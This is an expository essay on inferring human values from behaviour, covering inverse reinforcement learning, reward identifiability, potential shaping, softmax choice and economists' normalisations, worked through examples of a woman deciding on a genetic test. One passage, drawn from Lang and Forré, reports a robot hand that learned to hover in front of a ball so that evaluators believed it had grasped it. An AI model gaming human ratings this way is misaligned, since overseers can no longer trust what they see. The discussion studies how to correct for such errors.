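# Identifying human values from behaviour, emotion and bodily signals

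## The problem of working out what someone values

Value learning means trying to infer what a person cares about from evidence such as their choices. Economists have practised a form of it, revealed preference analysis, since Paul Samuelson's work of 1938. Computer scientists took it up around 2000 because they wanted machines that could pursue people's goals without anyone having to write those goals down first. Both fields found this difficult because people's actions depend on what they want, what they believe and how well they reason, and an observer usually sees only the actions.

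Few people at risk of Huntington disease, an inherited brain disorder, take the blood test that can tell them for certain whether they carry the gene expansion that leads to it. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) explained this by a wish to keep hoping. Without a result, people can believe that they are healthy and enjoy the belief, though they plan their lives less well. Klinowski and Paulsen (2013), in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, replied that the disease can also damage a patient's ability to notice symptoms, an injury unrelated to hope. Some people in the data put their own risk at zero when an examiner's observations indicated a risk of 99 percent or higher. Klinowski and Paulsen still accept that the wish to hope plays a part, especially for people who do not carry the gene expansion. How a doctor should respond to a refusal depends on the reason for it. If patients are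 protecting their hope, the doctor should take care not to reveal a result by accident. If they cannot notice their own symptoms, an early test may be very useful to the relatives who will look after them.

The problem is just as clear in healthy people. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, uses the example of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the other player refuses, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimental economists have interpreted this as a preference for fairness. Manski imagines six kinds of proposer, each with one of two aims (the most money for oneself, or a good outcome for both players) and one of three beliefs about which offers the other player would accept. Four of the six offer exactly half, but two of those four are selfish and offer half only because they think a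 smaller offer is too likely to be refused.

### One choice, three explanations

Both fields define the problem precisely using the Markov decision process, a model of someone who acts repeatedly in a world that responds partly by chance. Rawat and Rust (2026) describe its parts in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the two fields. The invented example that follows shows how those parts fit together.

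A woman has a 50% chance of carrying the gene for a serious illness. She is in one of three *states*: untested, aware that she carries the gene, or aware that she does not. Each year while she is untested, she can take one of two *actions*, testing or waiting. Once she has a result, she has no more decisions to make. The *transition function* gives the probability of each next state. Waiting leaves her untested, and testing moves her to each of the other two states with probability ½. The example leaves out the course of the illness.

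A *reward function*, R, gives each state and action a number and serves as the formal stand-in for what she values. Say that a year of waiting is worth 6 to her and the year of the test 5, because the procedure is unpleasant. Each later year is worth 2 after a bad result and 8 after a good one. The *discount factor*, β, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they lie. Here it is 0.9, so that a reward next year counts for nine-tenths of the same reward now. A *policy*, π, is the rule that says what she does, or with what probability, in each state. The value of a policy from a starting state s₀ is the discounted sum of the rewards she can expect under it:

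V_π(s₀) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + βR(s₁, a₁) + β²R(s₂, a₂) + …]

A reward of r every year for ever is worth r / (1 − 0.9), or 10r. Waiting for ever is therefore worth 60, while testing at once is worth 5 + 0.9 × (½ × 20 + ½ × 80) = 50. She waits, which is her best choice.

She might instead value a year after a bad result at 5, since she could at least plan for what is coming, and a year after a good one at 9. Testing is then worth 5 + 0.9 × (½ × 50 + ½ × 90) = 68, against the same 60 for waiting, so with these values she ought to take the test. But she will wait if she wrongly believes she has a 90% chance of carrying the gene, because testing then seems worth only 53.6. She will also wait if she knows the odds but considers only the current year, in which testing brings 5 and waiting 6.

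| Explanation | Yearly reward after a bad / good result | How she gets from values to a choice | Test / wait, as she sees it | Value lost by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dread | 2 / 8 | Correct odds, full foresight | 50 / 60 | 0 |
| Pessimism | 5 / 9 | Believes the risk is 9 in 10 | 53.6 / 60 | 8 |
| Short sight | 5 / 9 | Looks one year ahead | 5 / 6 | 8 |

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call what the middle column describes the *planner*, a function p that takes a reward function and returns a policy, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all of a person's rationality, errors and biases, and they include false beliefs in it, along with forgetfulness and limited planning. Economists more often model beliefs separately. Rawat and Rust, for example, treat a person's own estimate of the transition probabilities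 as a separate unknown, alongside the reward and the discount factor. Under either approach, each row of the table is a complete explanation of the same behaviour.

The last column gives the *regret* of waiting, which is the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy she follows, both calculated from her true reward function and the true odds. The choice of explanation matters because a machine that acts on the wrong one can leave her with regret. If the machine leaves her alone, her regret is 0 if she dreads bad news and 8 if she is pessimistic or short-sighted. If it talks her into the test when she does dread bad news, her regret is 10.

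*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is the usual name in computer science for inferring the reward function from observed behaviour. Most IRL methods assume a planner in advance, commonly one that chooses the best action or does so with some random noise. Such a method would conclude that the short-sighted woman dreads the result. But her short-sightedness may not be an error, because somebody who truly cared nothing for next year would behave the same way without making a mistake.

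### Too little data, and data that cannot decide

An observer who watched the woman for another thirty years would see her keep waiting, and a million women exactly like her would also wait. Every row of the table predicts this, so these observations would not help show which row is right.

More data would settle some questions about her. If her policy were to test with probability one in ten each year, a few years of watching would give only a rough estimate of that probability, but records of several thousand such women would give a good one. In 1949 the econometrician Tjalling Koopmans separated questions like this from those that more data cannot settle, in a passage that Manski (2022) quotes at length in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*. Koopmans proposed supposing that the observer already knows the whole probability distribution from which the observations come, and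 then asking what remains in doubt. A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out, and *partially identifiable* if the data would leave a set of candidates. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the second term to reward functions in this sense, because several of them are typically compatible with one policy. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same kind of assumption as Koopmans: their observer knows the person's policy and surroundings perfectly, and so has nothing more to learn by watching.

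How much doubt remains about someone's values depends on what the observer can assume about that person. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour is not enough to identify the reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an extreme case, in which a reward that is the same everywhere makes every behaviour optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann find that when people may make mistakes, behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

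According to Manski's 2022 paper, the only remedies for an identification problem are stronger assumptions and a different kind of data. For the woman who waits, assuming full foresight and correct beliefs would rule out short sight and pessimism, though the assumption might be false. A different kind of data could come from asking her what she thinks her chances are. In 2004, Manski recommended asking people about their expectations, after concluding that economists can seldom defend their guesses about them. If she answered "nine in ten", we would know she was pessimistic, but if she answered "one in two", dread and short sight would both remain possible explanations.

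### When a machine needs values at all

These problems don't arise for a machine that only has to copy behaviour. *Imitation learning*, also called behaviour cloning, fits a policy directly to records of states and actions, without assuming that the actions were good. A policy trained on the woman's past behaviour would recommend waiting, and it would reproduce her conduct without modelling her reasons for waiting.

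Suppose a new treatment would, after one year, put anyone with a bad result in the same position as someone with a good one. The imitator has only records of waiting, so it would still recommend waiting. A learner with a reward function can recalculate. Testing is now worth 74.3 under the reward function that goes with dread and 84.2 under the other, while waiting is worth 60 under both, so the learner can recommend the test without finding out which function is true. Rawat and Rust report more generally that some predictions about changed circumstances hold even when the reward function is ambiguous. Other predictions depend on which function is true. For example, if a clinic only explained the true odds, the pessimist would change her mind but the woman who dreads the result would not.

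Estimating people's preferences helps economists predict how they would respond to policies they have rarely or never faced. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily and has seldom varied the tax, so economists could not use past behaviour under other rates to predict the effect of a cut. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated drivers' preferences under the existing taxes and then computed what the same drivers would do under different ones. Gillingham's team found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel could leave most citizens better off, raise more total revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. The largest application of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, improved the quality of recommended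 routes by 16 to 24 percent.

A machine also needs to know a person's values to do better than that person. *What is ambitious value learning?* points out that imitation can at best match human performance. A system that knew what people care about might pursue it more capably than they do, but to improve on someone's conduct it must know which parts were mistakes. Dread and short sight in the table differ in whether the woman is making a mistake, and her behaviour does not show which applies.

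Even if every observed choice had a single correct reading, behaviour would still leave some values unknown, because people care about many things they have never had occasion to act on. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in one's bedroom, and proposes inferring such values from other values. Someone who gets a flu vaccination presumably does so to avoid the flu. A learner that infers this reason can predict much else about that person, while one that simply attaches a reward to being vaccinated cannot. This method depends on inferring the right reasons, so it does not remove the ambiguity of the choices it starts from.

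### Feelings as a further source of evidence

If someone's choices do not settle what they value, their feelings are an obvious place to look next. Researchers commonly describe *affect*, the general term for feeling, by its *valence* (how pleasant or unpleasant it is) and its *arousal* (how activated the person is). The classical picture, according to *Sense-Making phase transition framework for Affect* (2026), is the circumplex model, which places affective states on a plane with these as its axes. Terror and elation are both high in arousal but far apart in valence, while contentment is pleasant and calm. *Interoception* is the nervous system's sensing and interpretation of the body's internal state, including heartbeat, breathing and hunger.

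The proposal examined here comes from Sennesh and Ramstead (2025), *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*. They hold that affect is the core process by which people evaluate anything, and that it rests on interoception. They conclude that a machine meant to share human values should model how affective states form in people and which facts about the body give rise to them. Their own model, the affective-taxis hypothesis, traces valence back to the way simple animals steer towards some things and away from others. They suggest that such a model might serve as an *inductive bias* (whatever makes a learner prefer some explanations to others that fit the data equally well) and so might overcome the ambiguity that IRL cannot resolve. They regard self-report as a poor measure of preference, but that objection does not obviously apply to Manski's suggestion of asking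 people about their beliefs.

In Manski's terms, the proposal combines the two remedies. A pulse reading is a new kind of data, and a model of how feelings arise is a stronger assumption. Without that model, the reading would mean very little. Sennesh and Ramstead note that a person may interpret a raised heartbeat as romantic attraction or as the effect of exercise, depending on what they believe. An inductive bias also helps only if it favours the true explanation. For example, the assumption that everybody has perfect foresight is an inductive bias that leads to the wrong conclusion about the short-sighted woman.

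Suppose the clinic telephones the woman who has been putting off her test, and her heart begins to race. This might be evidence against short-sightedness, since someone who never looks past the current year has little reason for alarm. But it does not distinguish dread from pessimism. Her heart could be racing because a bad result would be terrible for her, or because she thinks a bad result is nearly certain. To tell which, an observer would need to know how much of the feeling comes from what she wants and how much from what she expects.

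## What choices leave open when the chooser is rational

Suppose the woman who keeps putting off her test knows the true odds and makes no mistakes. That rules out pessimism and short-sightedness as explanations, but many reward functions still fit her choices.

Write w for the reward of a year of waiting, t for the year of the test, and b and g for each year after a bad or a good result. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting for ever is worth 10w and testing at once is worth t + 4.5b + 4.5g. She waits if

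10w ≥ t + 4.5(b + g)

and an observer who sees only that she waits can conclude nothing more. The dread explanation, with w = 6, t = 5, b = 2 and g = 8, passes because 60 is more than 50. But b = 5 and g = 5 give exactly the same 60 and 50. A woman with those values does not mind which result she gets; she just likes life less once she knows. So even if we grant that she is perfectly rational, her waiting is no evidence that she dreads bad news in particular.

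The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell derived the general version of this inequality in 2000, in the paper that introduced IRL in its standard form. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* restates their theorem. A policy π is optimal for the rewards R exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward of each state, P_π and P_a are the tables of probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a, I is the identity matrix, and γ is the discount factor, which economists write as β. The factor (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the long-run value of each state, and the full condition requires that no departure from the policy leads to better states on average. Each line is a linear inequality, so the rewards that fit the behaviour fill a whole region. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward function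 in that region under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin, with a penalty on large rewards. This choice is an inductive bias that the behaviour itself does not justify.

### Three changes that leave the best policy alone

The region always includes constant rewards, which make any behaviour optimal. If w, t, b and g all equal c, both sides of the woman's inequality are 10c, so waiting and testing are equally good. Further observation cannot remove this ambiguity, because a reward of zero everywhere satisfies every inequality of this kind.

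Rescaling all four numbers, by doubling them or adding 3 to each, also leaves the inequality unchanged. This amounts to a change of units, like counting in cents instead of dollars, and is harmless for one person's decisions. It matters when a machine has to weigh one person's interests against another's, because doubling one person's numbers doubles their influence on the total.

*Potential shaping* is less obvious and does more damage. Choose any function Φ, the potential, that gives each state a number. Then replace the reward R for going from state s to state s′ with

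R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a man lives in either a village or a city, and each year he can stay or move. A year in the village is worth 1 to him, a year in the city 2, and a year spent moving 0. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 0 for the village and 10 for the city.

| | Stay in village | Move to city | Stay in city | Move to village |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward R | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Shaped reward R′ | 1 | 9 | 1 | −10 |
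| Long-run value under R | 17.2 | 18 | 20 | 16.2 |
| Long-run value under R′ | 17.2 | 18 | 10 | 6.2 |

The long-run values assume that he chooses as well as he can in later years. Under both functions he should move to the city and stay there, by the same margins: moving beats staying in the village by 0.8, and staying in the city beats leaving it by 3.8. The margins match because, whatever happens, the potential Φ(s′) added in one year is subtracted in the next. Every plan that starts from state s₀ therefore loses the same amount, Φ(s₀), and the ranking of plans does not change. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this holds in every environment.

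The functions R and R′ both fit the man's moves, but they describe quite different people. Under R, he likes living in the city. Under R′, he finds the two places equally good to live in, but enjoys arriving in the city and hates leaving it. A friend who wanted to know whether city life suits him would get a different answer from each function.

Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, who restated Ng and Russell's theorem, sort such ambiguities by whether experiments could remove them. *Representational* unidentifiability covers the constant reward and the choice of units, which no experiment can remove. *Experimental* unidentifiability is any other ambiguity that remains after observing the agent in one environment. In their example, an agent in a maze takes the shortest path to a square x, which passes through another square, y. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps y is too, though less so.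 An experimenter can find out by moving the walls, for instance so that x is eleven steps away and y only four, and seeing whether the agent settles for y.

An experimenter with complete control could go much further. In Amin and Singh's procedure, the experimenter first finds the agent's best and worst states by offering choices between pairs. For every other state, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying there for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is about to switch. Those odds place the state on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Amin and Singh themselves call this much control unrealistic, and nobody has it over a person's life. Without experiments, though, the results can be poor. In their simulated mazes of 100 squares, where the best square was worth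 10, the most accurate estimate from a single maze was still off by more than 5 on some square.

Their procedure recovers rewards that depend only on the state. If a reward can also depend on the previous state, as in the shaped row of the table, we can't tell R from R′ by rearranging the man's world while his discount factor stays at 0.9. Shaping is like a change of units in that respect, although valuing a place is different from valuing arriving there.

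### What inconsistency reveals

A perfectly rational person who slightly prefers the city behaves just like one who would give anything to live there. If people sometimes take the worse option, and do so more often when less is at stake, their choices carry more information. The usual model of this is *softmax* choice, in which the ratio of two probabilities depends on the gap in value:

log [π(a|s) / π(a′|s)] = [Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)] / λ

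Q(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action a in state s, and λ sets how noisy the choices are. With λ = 1, the man in the village moves to the city 69 percent of the time and, once there, leaves 2 percent of the time. If all his rewards doubled, he would move 83 percent of the time, so rescaling the rewards now changes his behaviour. The constant reward can also be detected, because someone who had it would choose completely at random.

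In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out exactly how much a policy leaves open about the reward behind it. An optimal policy determines the reward only up to changes that preserve the set of best actions in each state. A softmax policy determines it up to potential shaping and redistribution of reward among the possible outcomes of a risky act that keeps the average the same. The woman's two sets of values differ by such a redistribution, so if she chose by softmax, she would take the test equally often whether she dreaded bad news or merely disliked knowing.

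All of the extra precision comes from the assumption about noise. An observer who does not know λ cannot tell whether a person chooses consistently because their preferences are strong or because their choices contain little noise, since doubling both the rewards and λ leaves the predicted choices unchanged. It is also unclear what the noise represents. Rawat and Rust point out that economists usually attribute it to circumstances that the chooser sees and the observer does not, while some methods in computer science treat it as error and others as a liking for variety. The formula is much the same in each case, but treating the noise as error could wrongly classify a person's decision to leave the city because a parent is ill as a mistake.

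Cao and colleagues explain why shaping survives even so. Take any softmax policy and any function v that says how good it is to be in each state. Then exactly one reward function produces that policy and has v as its value function:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

The expectation is taken over the states the act may lead to. The observer can choose v freely. Counting confirms this. The man has four rewards and his behaviour supplies two independent probabilities, so two numbers remain open, one for each place. If v is zero everywhere, the formula reduces to R = λ log π, which amounts to assuming that he does everything for its immediate reward. Cao and colleagues note that many IRL methods implicitly make a similar assumption about the people being observed.

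### Watching the same values at work twice

One set of observations does not separate this year's reward from the value of the years that follow, but Cao and colleagues prove that two sets can. If two softmax choosers share a reward function but have different discount factors, or face sufficiently different transition probabilities, their policies together determine that function up to a constant.

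Suppose the man has a sister with the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.4. If they both have the original reward R, she stays in the village, because staying is worth 1.67 to her and moving only 1.33. If they both have R′, she moves at once, because the move brings a reward of 9. Her brother behaves the same way under R and R′, so only her behaviour shows which one they have.

The method works only if the two situations differ in the right respects. Cao and colleagues express this condition as a system of linear equations in which every solution must shift at least one chooser's value function by a constant. The village and the city satisfy it with any two discount factors, but the woman's problem does not. Her choice depends only on the sum b + g, however patient she is, so we cannot learn from varying her patience whether a bad result would be worse for her than a good one. Changing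 the odds would help. At a risk of one in ten, a woman who dreads bad news values the test at 71.6 and takes it, while a woman who only dislikes knowing still values it at 50 and waits. Even when the condition holds, small errors in the estimated probabilities can lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

Kim and colleagues (2021) found a related way to identify rewards in tasks that end at a known date, and Cao and colleagues extended it to settings that involve chance. In the last period, a person considers only the immediate reward and a final payoff that the observer knows. Earlier choices take in more of the future, so comparing early and late choices serves the same purpose as comparing choices under two discount factors. The person must also be able to reach every state in the same number of steps. A sailor who spends alternate months at sea and ashore, whatever he does, fails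 this condition. Adding a constant to the reward of every month at sea and subtracting a slightly larger one from every month ashore would not change any of his decisions, so nobody could learn from them whether he prefers sea or shore.

These conditions are hard to meet with real people. An observer has to know that two people want the same things, or that one person's values stayed the same while their patience or circumstances changed. The result for different environments also assumes that reward depends only on the state and the action. If it depends on the outcome, as it does for someone who cares about arriving in the city and not about setting out, the observer again cannot distinguish rewards that differ only by shaping.

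The proofs also assume that people discount *exponentially*, with each year of delay cutting a reward's value by the same proportion. According to Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, research on behaviour favours *hyperbolic* discounting, which in its simplest form divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t. In their example, a gym membership costs 1. Exercising one step later gives a reward of −16, followed by 30 a step after that. Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. At the gym door, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is worth 0. A resolute person buys the membership and exercises. A naïve person buys it but goes home, and a sophisticated person foresees this and never buys it.

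Skalse and Abate prove that softmax versions of all three leave the reward too ambiguous for some purposes. In nearly every environment, another reward function produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy under exponential discounting, unless the two kinds of discounting give the next step the same weight relative to the present. A machine that learned from the gym-goer's behaviour therefore could not work out what a steadily patient version of that person ought to do. Two reward functions can produce the same behaviour at one level of patience and different behaviour at another. This helps an observer who sees both levels, as in the example with the sister, but misleads an observer who sees only one.

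### Which ambiguities do harm

An observer only needs to resolve the ambiguities that affect how the answer will be used. Skalse and colleagues use this idea to rank sources of evidence. One source is no more ambiguous than another if any two reward functions that would produce the same evidence from the first would also produce the same evidence from the second. The same relation can hold between a source and an application. The application tolerates the source's ambiguity if all the reward functions that the source leaves open would give the same result.

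Suppose an observer can also ask the man to compare possible courses of life, and that his answers have softmax noise. If we set aside events that can never happen, unlimited data of each kind would leave the following open.

| Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Comparisons of short stretches, down to a single step | Nothing |
| Comparisons of whole courses from the possible starting states | Shaping with a potential that is equal at all the starting states |
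| Softmax choices | Any shaping, and moving reward between chance outcomes |
| Optimal choices | Any change that keeps the same best actions |

The example of the village and the city shows why comparisons reveal more. When he chooses, he only weighs futures he can reach from where he is. If he could choose where to begin, he would start in the city under the original reward R (20 against 18) and in the village under the shaped reward R′ (18 against 10). Asked about single years, he would prefer the city to the village under R and be indifferent under R′. These results depend heavily on the noise. Skalse and colleagues note that perfectly consistent comparisons are less informative, since they give only the order of the options and not the distances between them.

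Almost any of this evidence is enough to compute a best policy for the same environment. A machine planning the man's moves would do equally well with R or R′. Perfectly consistent comparisons are the exception, because they provide only an ordering of outcomes, which is not enough for decisions that involve risk. In a new environment, the other kinds of evidence may not be enough either. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards depend on outcomes, a reward function learned from choices may be practically unconstrained wherever the transition probabilities have changed. In the woman's case, two reward functions that agreed at even odds led to opposite recommendations at odds of one in ten, so it would be reckless to use either to advise her sister, whose risk differs.

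They also prove that combining two sources reduces ambiguity if each can separate some reward functions that the other cannot. Most of the sources they examine have similar ambiguities within a single environment, so collecting more of the same kind of evidence achieves little.

### The economists' zero

Economists ran into the same problem in *dynamic discrete choice*, which models people who choose repeatedly among a few options while looking ahead. Rawat and Rust trace the proofs that choices do not identify the reward to Hotz and Miller in 1993 and Rust in 1994. The standard solution is to assume one action's reward in every state, typically zero. The number of unknown rewards then equals the number of independent choice probabilities, and each remaining reward has a single solution. The fixed action determines the level of value in each state, and the ratios of choice probabilities determine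 the difference in value between that action and each of the others.

Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous", and the man's case shows why. Suppose an economist sets the reward of staying put to zero in both places. Moving to the city then has a reward of 8, and leaving it has a reward of −11. These numbers fit his behaviour perfectly, but village life and city life come out equally good only because the economist assumed they were. Setting the reward of moving to zero would have recovered the true function, but his behaviour gives the economist no reason to prefer that assumption.

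Some predictions don't depend on which version of his rewards a model uses. If the city pays newcomers a sum worth 1 to them, for example, the payment adds 1 to the same act in every version, so the forecast is the same. But the forecasts differ if the city closes and anyone who sets out for it ends up back in the village. With the original rewards, he stays at home, but a model that attached the 8 to setting out would predict that he sets out every year, forever.

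An economist can sometimes justify setting the reward for an option to zero. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues (2026) of people who read fiction in instalments and can stop at any point. Someone who has given up on a story gets nothing more from it, so it is reasonable to set the reward for stopping to zero, both at that point and from then on. The study concerns only what the story is worth to the reader, so it doesn't need to account for the rest of the reader's life.

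A whole life has no background of that kind. Leaving a job or a marriage leads to another situation, which may itself be good or bad and is usually part of what the person is weighing up. Doing nothing is no better as a neutral point. For the woman at risk of Huntington disease, it may be the pleasant option, since it lets her go on hoping. If an economist set the reward of waiting to zero, and the reward of a year after either result to zero as well, only the reward of the test would be left to estimate, and it would come out at −10. The economist would have mistaken all of her dread for dislike of a medical procedure, and a doctor who believed the estimate might offer her a less painful test.

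To justify a zero for her, we would need either a reason to think that being in one situation is worth the same to her as being in another, or evidence from outside her choices of how much they differ. Her own comparisons of single years could provide that evidence if she were able to make them reliably. Without either, the zero is a normative assumption about what counts as her values, and no observation of her conduct can supply it. The assumption is easy to miss because a model with the wrong zero fits the data as well as a model with the right one.

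### When beliefs are unknown too

So far the observer has known what the chooser believes. Now suppose the woman puts her risk at q, which may differ from one in two. The test is then worth t + 9[qb + (1 − q)g] to her. Her belief and her rewards enter only as products, so a change in one can make up for a change in the other. With w = 6, t = 5 and g = 9 as before, if she believes the odds are even, she waits when a year after bad news is worth less than about 3.2 to her. That threshold rises to about 5 if she puts her risk at 72 percent, and falls to about −20 if she puts it at 10 percent. The observer therefore can't tell from her waiting alone whether she mildly dislikes the prospect of life after bad news and thinks bad news likely, or is horrified by it and thinks bad news unlikely.

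Having to infer beliefs also adds many unknowns. With ten states and two actions, choices yield ten independent probabilities, but Rawat and Rust's formulation has 20 rewards, a table of beliefs with 200 entries and a discount factor to find. Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. An observer can estimate those probabilities from records of what happened. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption, and it is clearly false for some of the people at risk of Huntington disease whom Klinowski and Paulsen describe.

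When people's rewards are obvious, researchers can instead infer their beliefs from their choices. Rawat and Rust cite work by Anderson and colleagues (2025) on professional tennis players, who we can safely assume want to win the game. Given a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, researchers can use the directions in which players serve to infer how they think each serve affects their chances. There are probably few other parts of life in which everyone's aims are so clear.

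Knowing that an agent has correct beliefs about familiar circumstances is not enough to predict what it will do in new ones. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study an artificial agent that maximises a utility (their term for the reward) that the observer can see. They also assume that the agent has learned exactly what each of its decisions does in the environment where the observer watches it. The agent might choose between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. The observer wants to predict which one it will choose for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a particular level.

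In the example, two-fifths of patients already have blood pressure at that level. Treatment 1 helps all of them and treatment 0 helps half. The other three-fifths may differ in ways that nobody has recorded, and no one has observed how they respond when their blood pressure is held at that level. The records are therefore consistent with treatment 1 helping anywhere from 40 to 100 percent of the new patients, and treatment 0 anywhere from 20 to 80 percent. The agent fills this gap with its internal model of the world, but the observer cannot tell how from its past decisions. Bellot and colleagues construct two such models that match everything the observer has seen but lead the agent to choose opposite treatments.

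The main theorem generalises this. An observer can rule out a decision exactly when the lowest value the agent could assign to some alternative exceeds the highest value it could assign to that decision. Watching the agent in more environments narrows these ranges of possible values. If the agent learns only that its surroundings have changed, but not how, the observer can rule out nothing. The same is true if the agent's utility is hidden and the observer can assume nothing about how it relates to what they can measure.

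Bellot and colleagues write about AI systems, but their argument applies to any agent that acts on a causal model of the world and maximises expected utility. A rational person would be at least as hard to predict, since the observer does not know the person's utility to begin with. The result also exposes a weakness in observing someone in two environments. Cao and colleagues can separate present reward from future value because they take the transition probabilities in both environments as given. If the person has mistaken beliefs about the new environment, the observer will attribute to the person's values some behaviour that comes from those beliefs.

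An observer who knew the chooser's beliefs could correct for them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops this idea for people who rate the behaviour of AI systems. It starts from an experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball but appeared to be holding it, and the evaluators approved. A system that treats this approval as approval of what the hand actually did learns to hover in front of the ball. If the system could infer that the evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball, it could attribute the approval to grasping.

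Lang and Forré describe each course of events by a list of features, such as "the ball is in the hand", and give each feature a number for the degree to which it is present. The evaluator assigns a reward to each feature. The true value of the events is the sum of these rewards, each multiplied by its feature's number. The evaluator's rating is the same sum, calculated with the numbers the evaluator *believes* are correct. Someone who knows the ratings and the beliefs can try to solve for the rewards.

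Whether this works depends on how much the beliefs vary. Suppose an evaluator cares about two things, that the hand grasps the ball and that the ball is undamaged, and believes both are true in every video. A rating of 10 could then mean 10 for the grasp and 0 for the undamaged ball, or 4 and 6. If the evaluator also rated a video in which the hand seemed to have grasped the ball and crushed it, and gave it a 7, the grasp would have to be worth 7 and the undamaged ball 3. Lang and Forré show that the ambiguity disappears if the combinations of features the evaluator believes in can be scaled and added together to produce every combination that can really occur.

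They concede that no one can specify a real person's beliefs exactly, or even list the features the person has in mind. A looser model is enough if it can represent every pattern of values and ratings that the true model allows and still passes the test for variety. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large AI models, but they have not tried this. Even with such a model, it would still be unclear what evidence, other than the ratings, could show that the beliefs in the model are the evaluator's own. They also assume that the evaluator may be wrong about what happened but always applies their own values to it correctly.

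## What choices leave open when the chooser may be irrational

If the woman who puts off her test is rational, her waiting rules out reward functions under which taking the test would be the better choice, but if she may be making a mistake, it doesn't rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this in one line. For any policy π, including hers, there is a planner p that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every reward function R, so each pair (p, R) fits her behaviour perfectly.

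This planner describes someone who would act the same way no matter what she wanted. Nobody believes that of a real person, but nothing she does could refute it. Watching a rational chooser in other surroundings can help show what she wants, but it would not help here, because π can already include what this person does in all of them.

We can also see the gap in terms of probability. To judge a reward function by her behaviour, an observer needs to know how likely that behaviour would be if she had those rewards:

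P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

The sum runs over all possible planners, and P(p) is the observer's prior belief about how people turn wants into actions. Without that prior, the sum cannot be computed. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that facts about what is do not by themselves imply what ought to be.

A machine that has to act for her might try to hedge, by choosing a policy that is tolerable under every reward function. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that hedging can only achieve so much:

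max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max_{π′, R} Reg(π′, R)

Reg(π, R) is the regret of following policy π when the true reward function is R, meaning the reward lost compared with the best policy. For any policy the machine picks, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half of the most that any policy could lose. This is because −R reverses the sign of every reward in R, so whatever a policy gains under one it loses under the other. Its regrets under R and −R therefore add up to the difference in reward between the best and worst policies, and at least one of them must be half that difference or more.

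Suppose a machine makes a single choice for a person between waiting and testing, and each option is worth between −1 and 1 to her. The most she can lose, compared with the better option, is 2. A machine that always picks waiting loses her 2 if waiting is worth −1 and testing 1, and a machine that always picks testing loses her 2 if those values are reversed. If the machine tosses a coin, she loses at most 1 on average, half the maximum, and no policy has a smaller worst-case loss.

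### Three pairs that fit anyone

The one-line proof leaves open whether some pairs are more believable than others. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three pairs that an observer can build from any policy, which they call degenerate because they fit the behaviour without explaining it. The first uses the planner from the proof, which they call indifferent, and sets all rewards to zero. The second uses a *greedy* planner, which takes whatever action has the highest immediate reward, and gives a reward of 1 to the action the person takes in each state and 0 to every other action. The third reverses both parts of the greedy pair. For the woman's single choice, the three pairs look like this.

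| Pair | Reward for waiting | Reward for testing | Planner's rule | Regret of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Wait, whatever the rewards | 0 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | Take the higher immediate reward | 0 |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | Take the lower immediate reward | 1 |

All three pairs account for her waiting. A machine that believed the indifferent pair would see no reason to help her or to avoid harming her. If it believed the greedy pair, it would try to keep her waiting even after a cure arrived, because waiting would be the only thing she valued. Under the anti-greedy pair, anything would be better for her than what she chooses.

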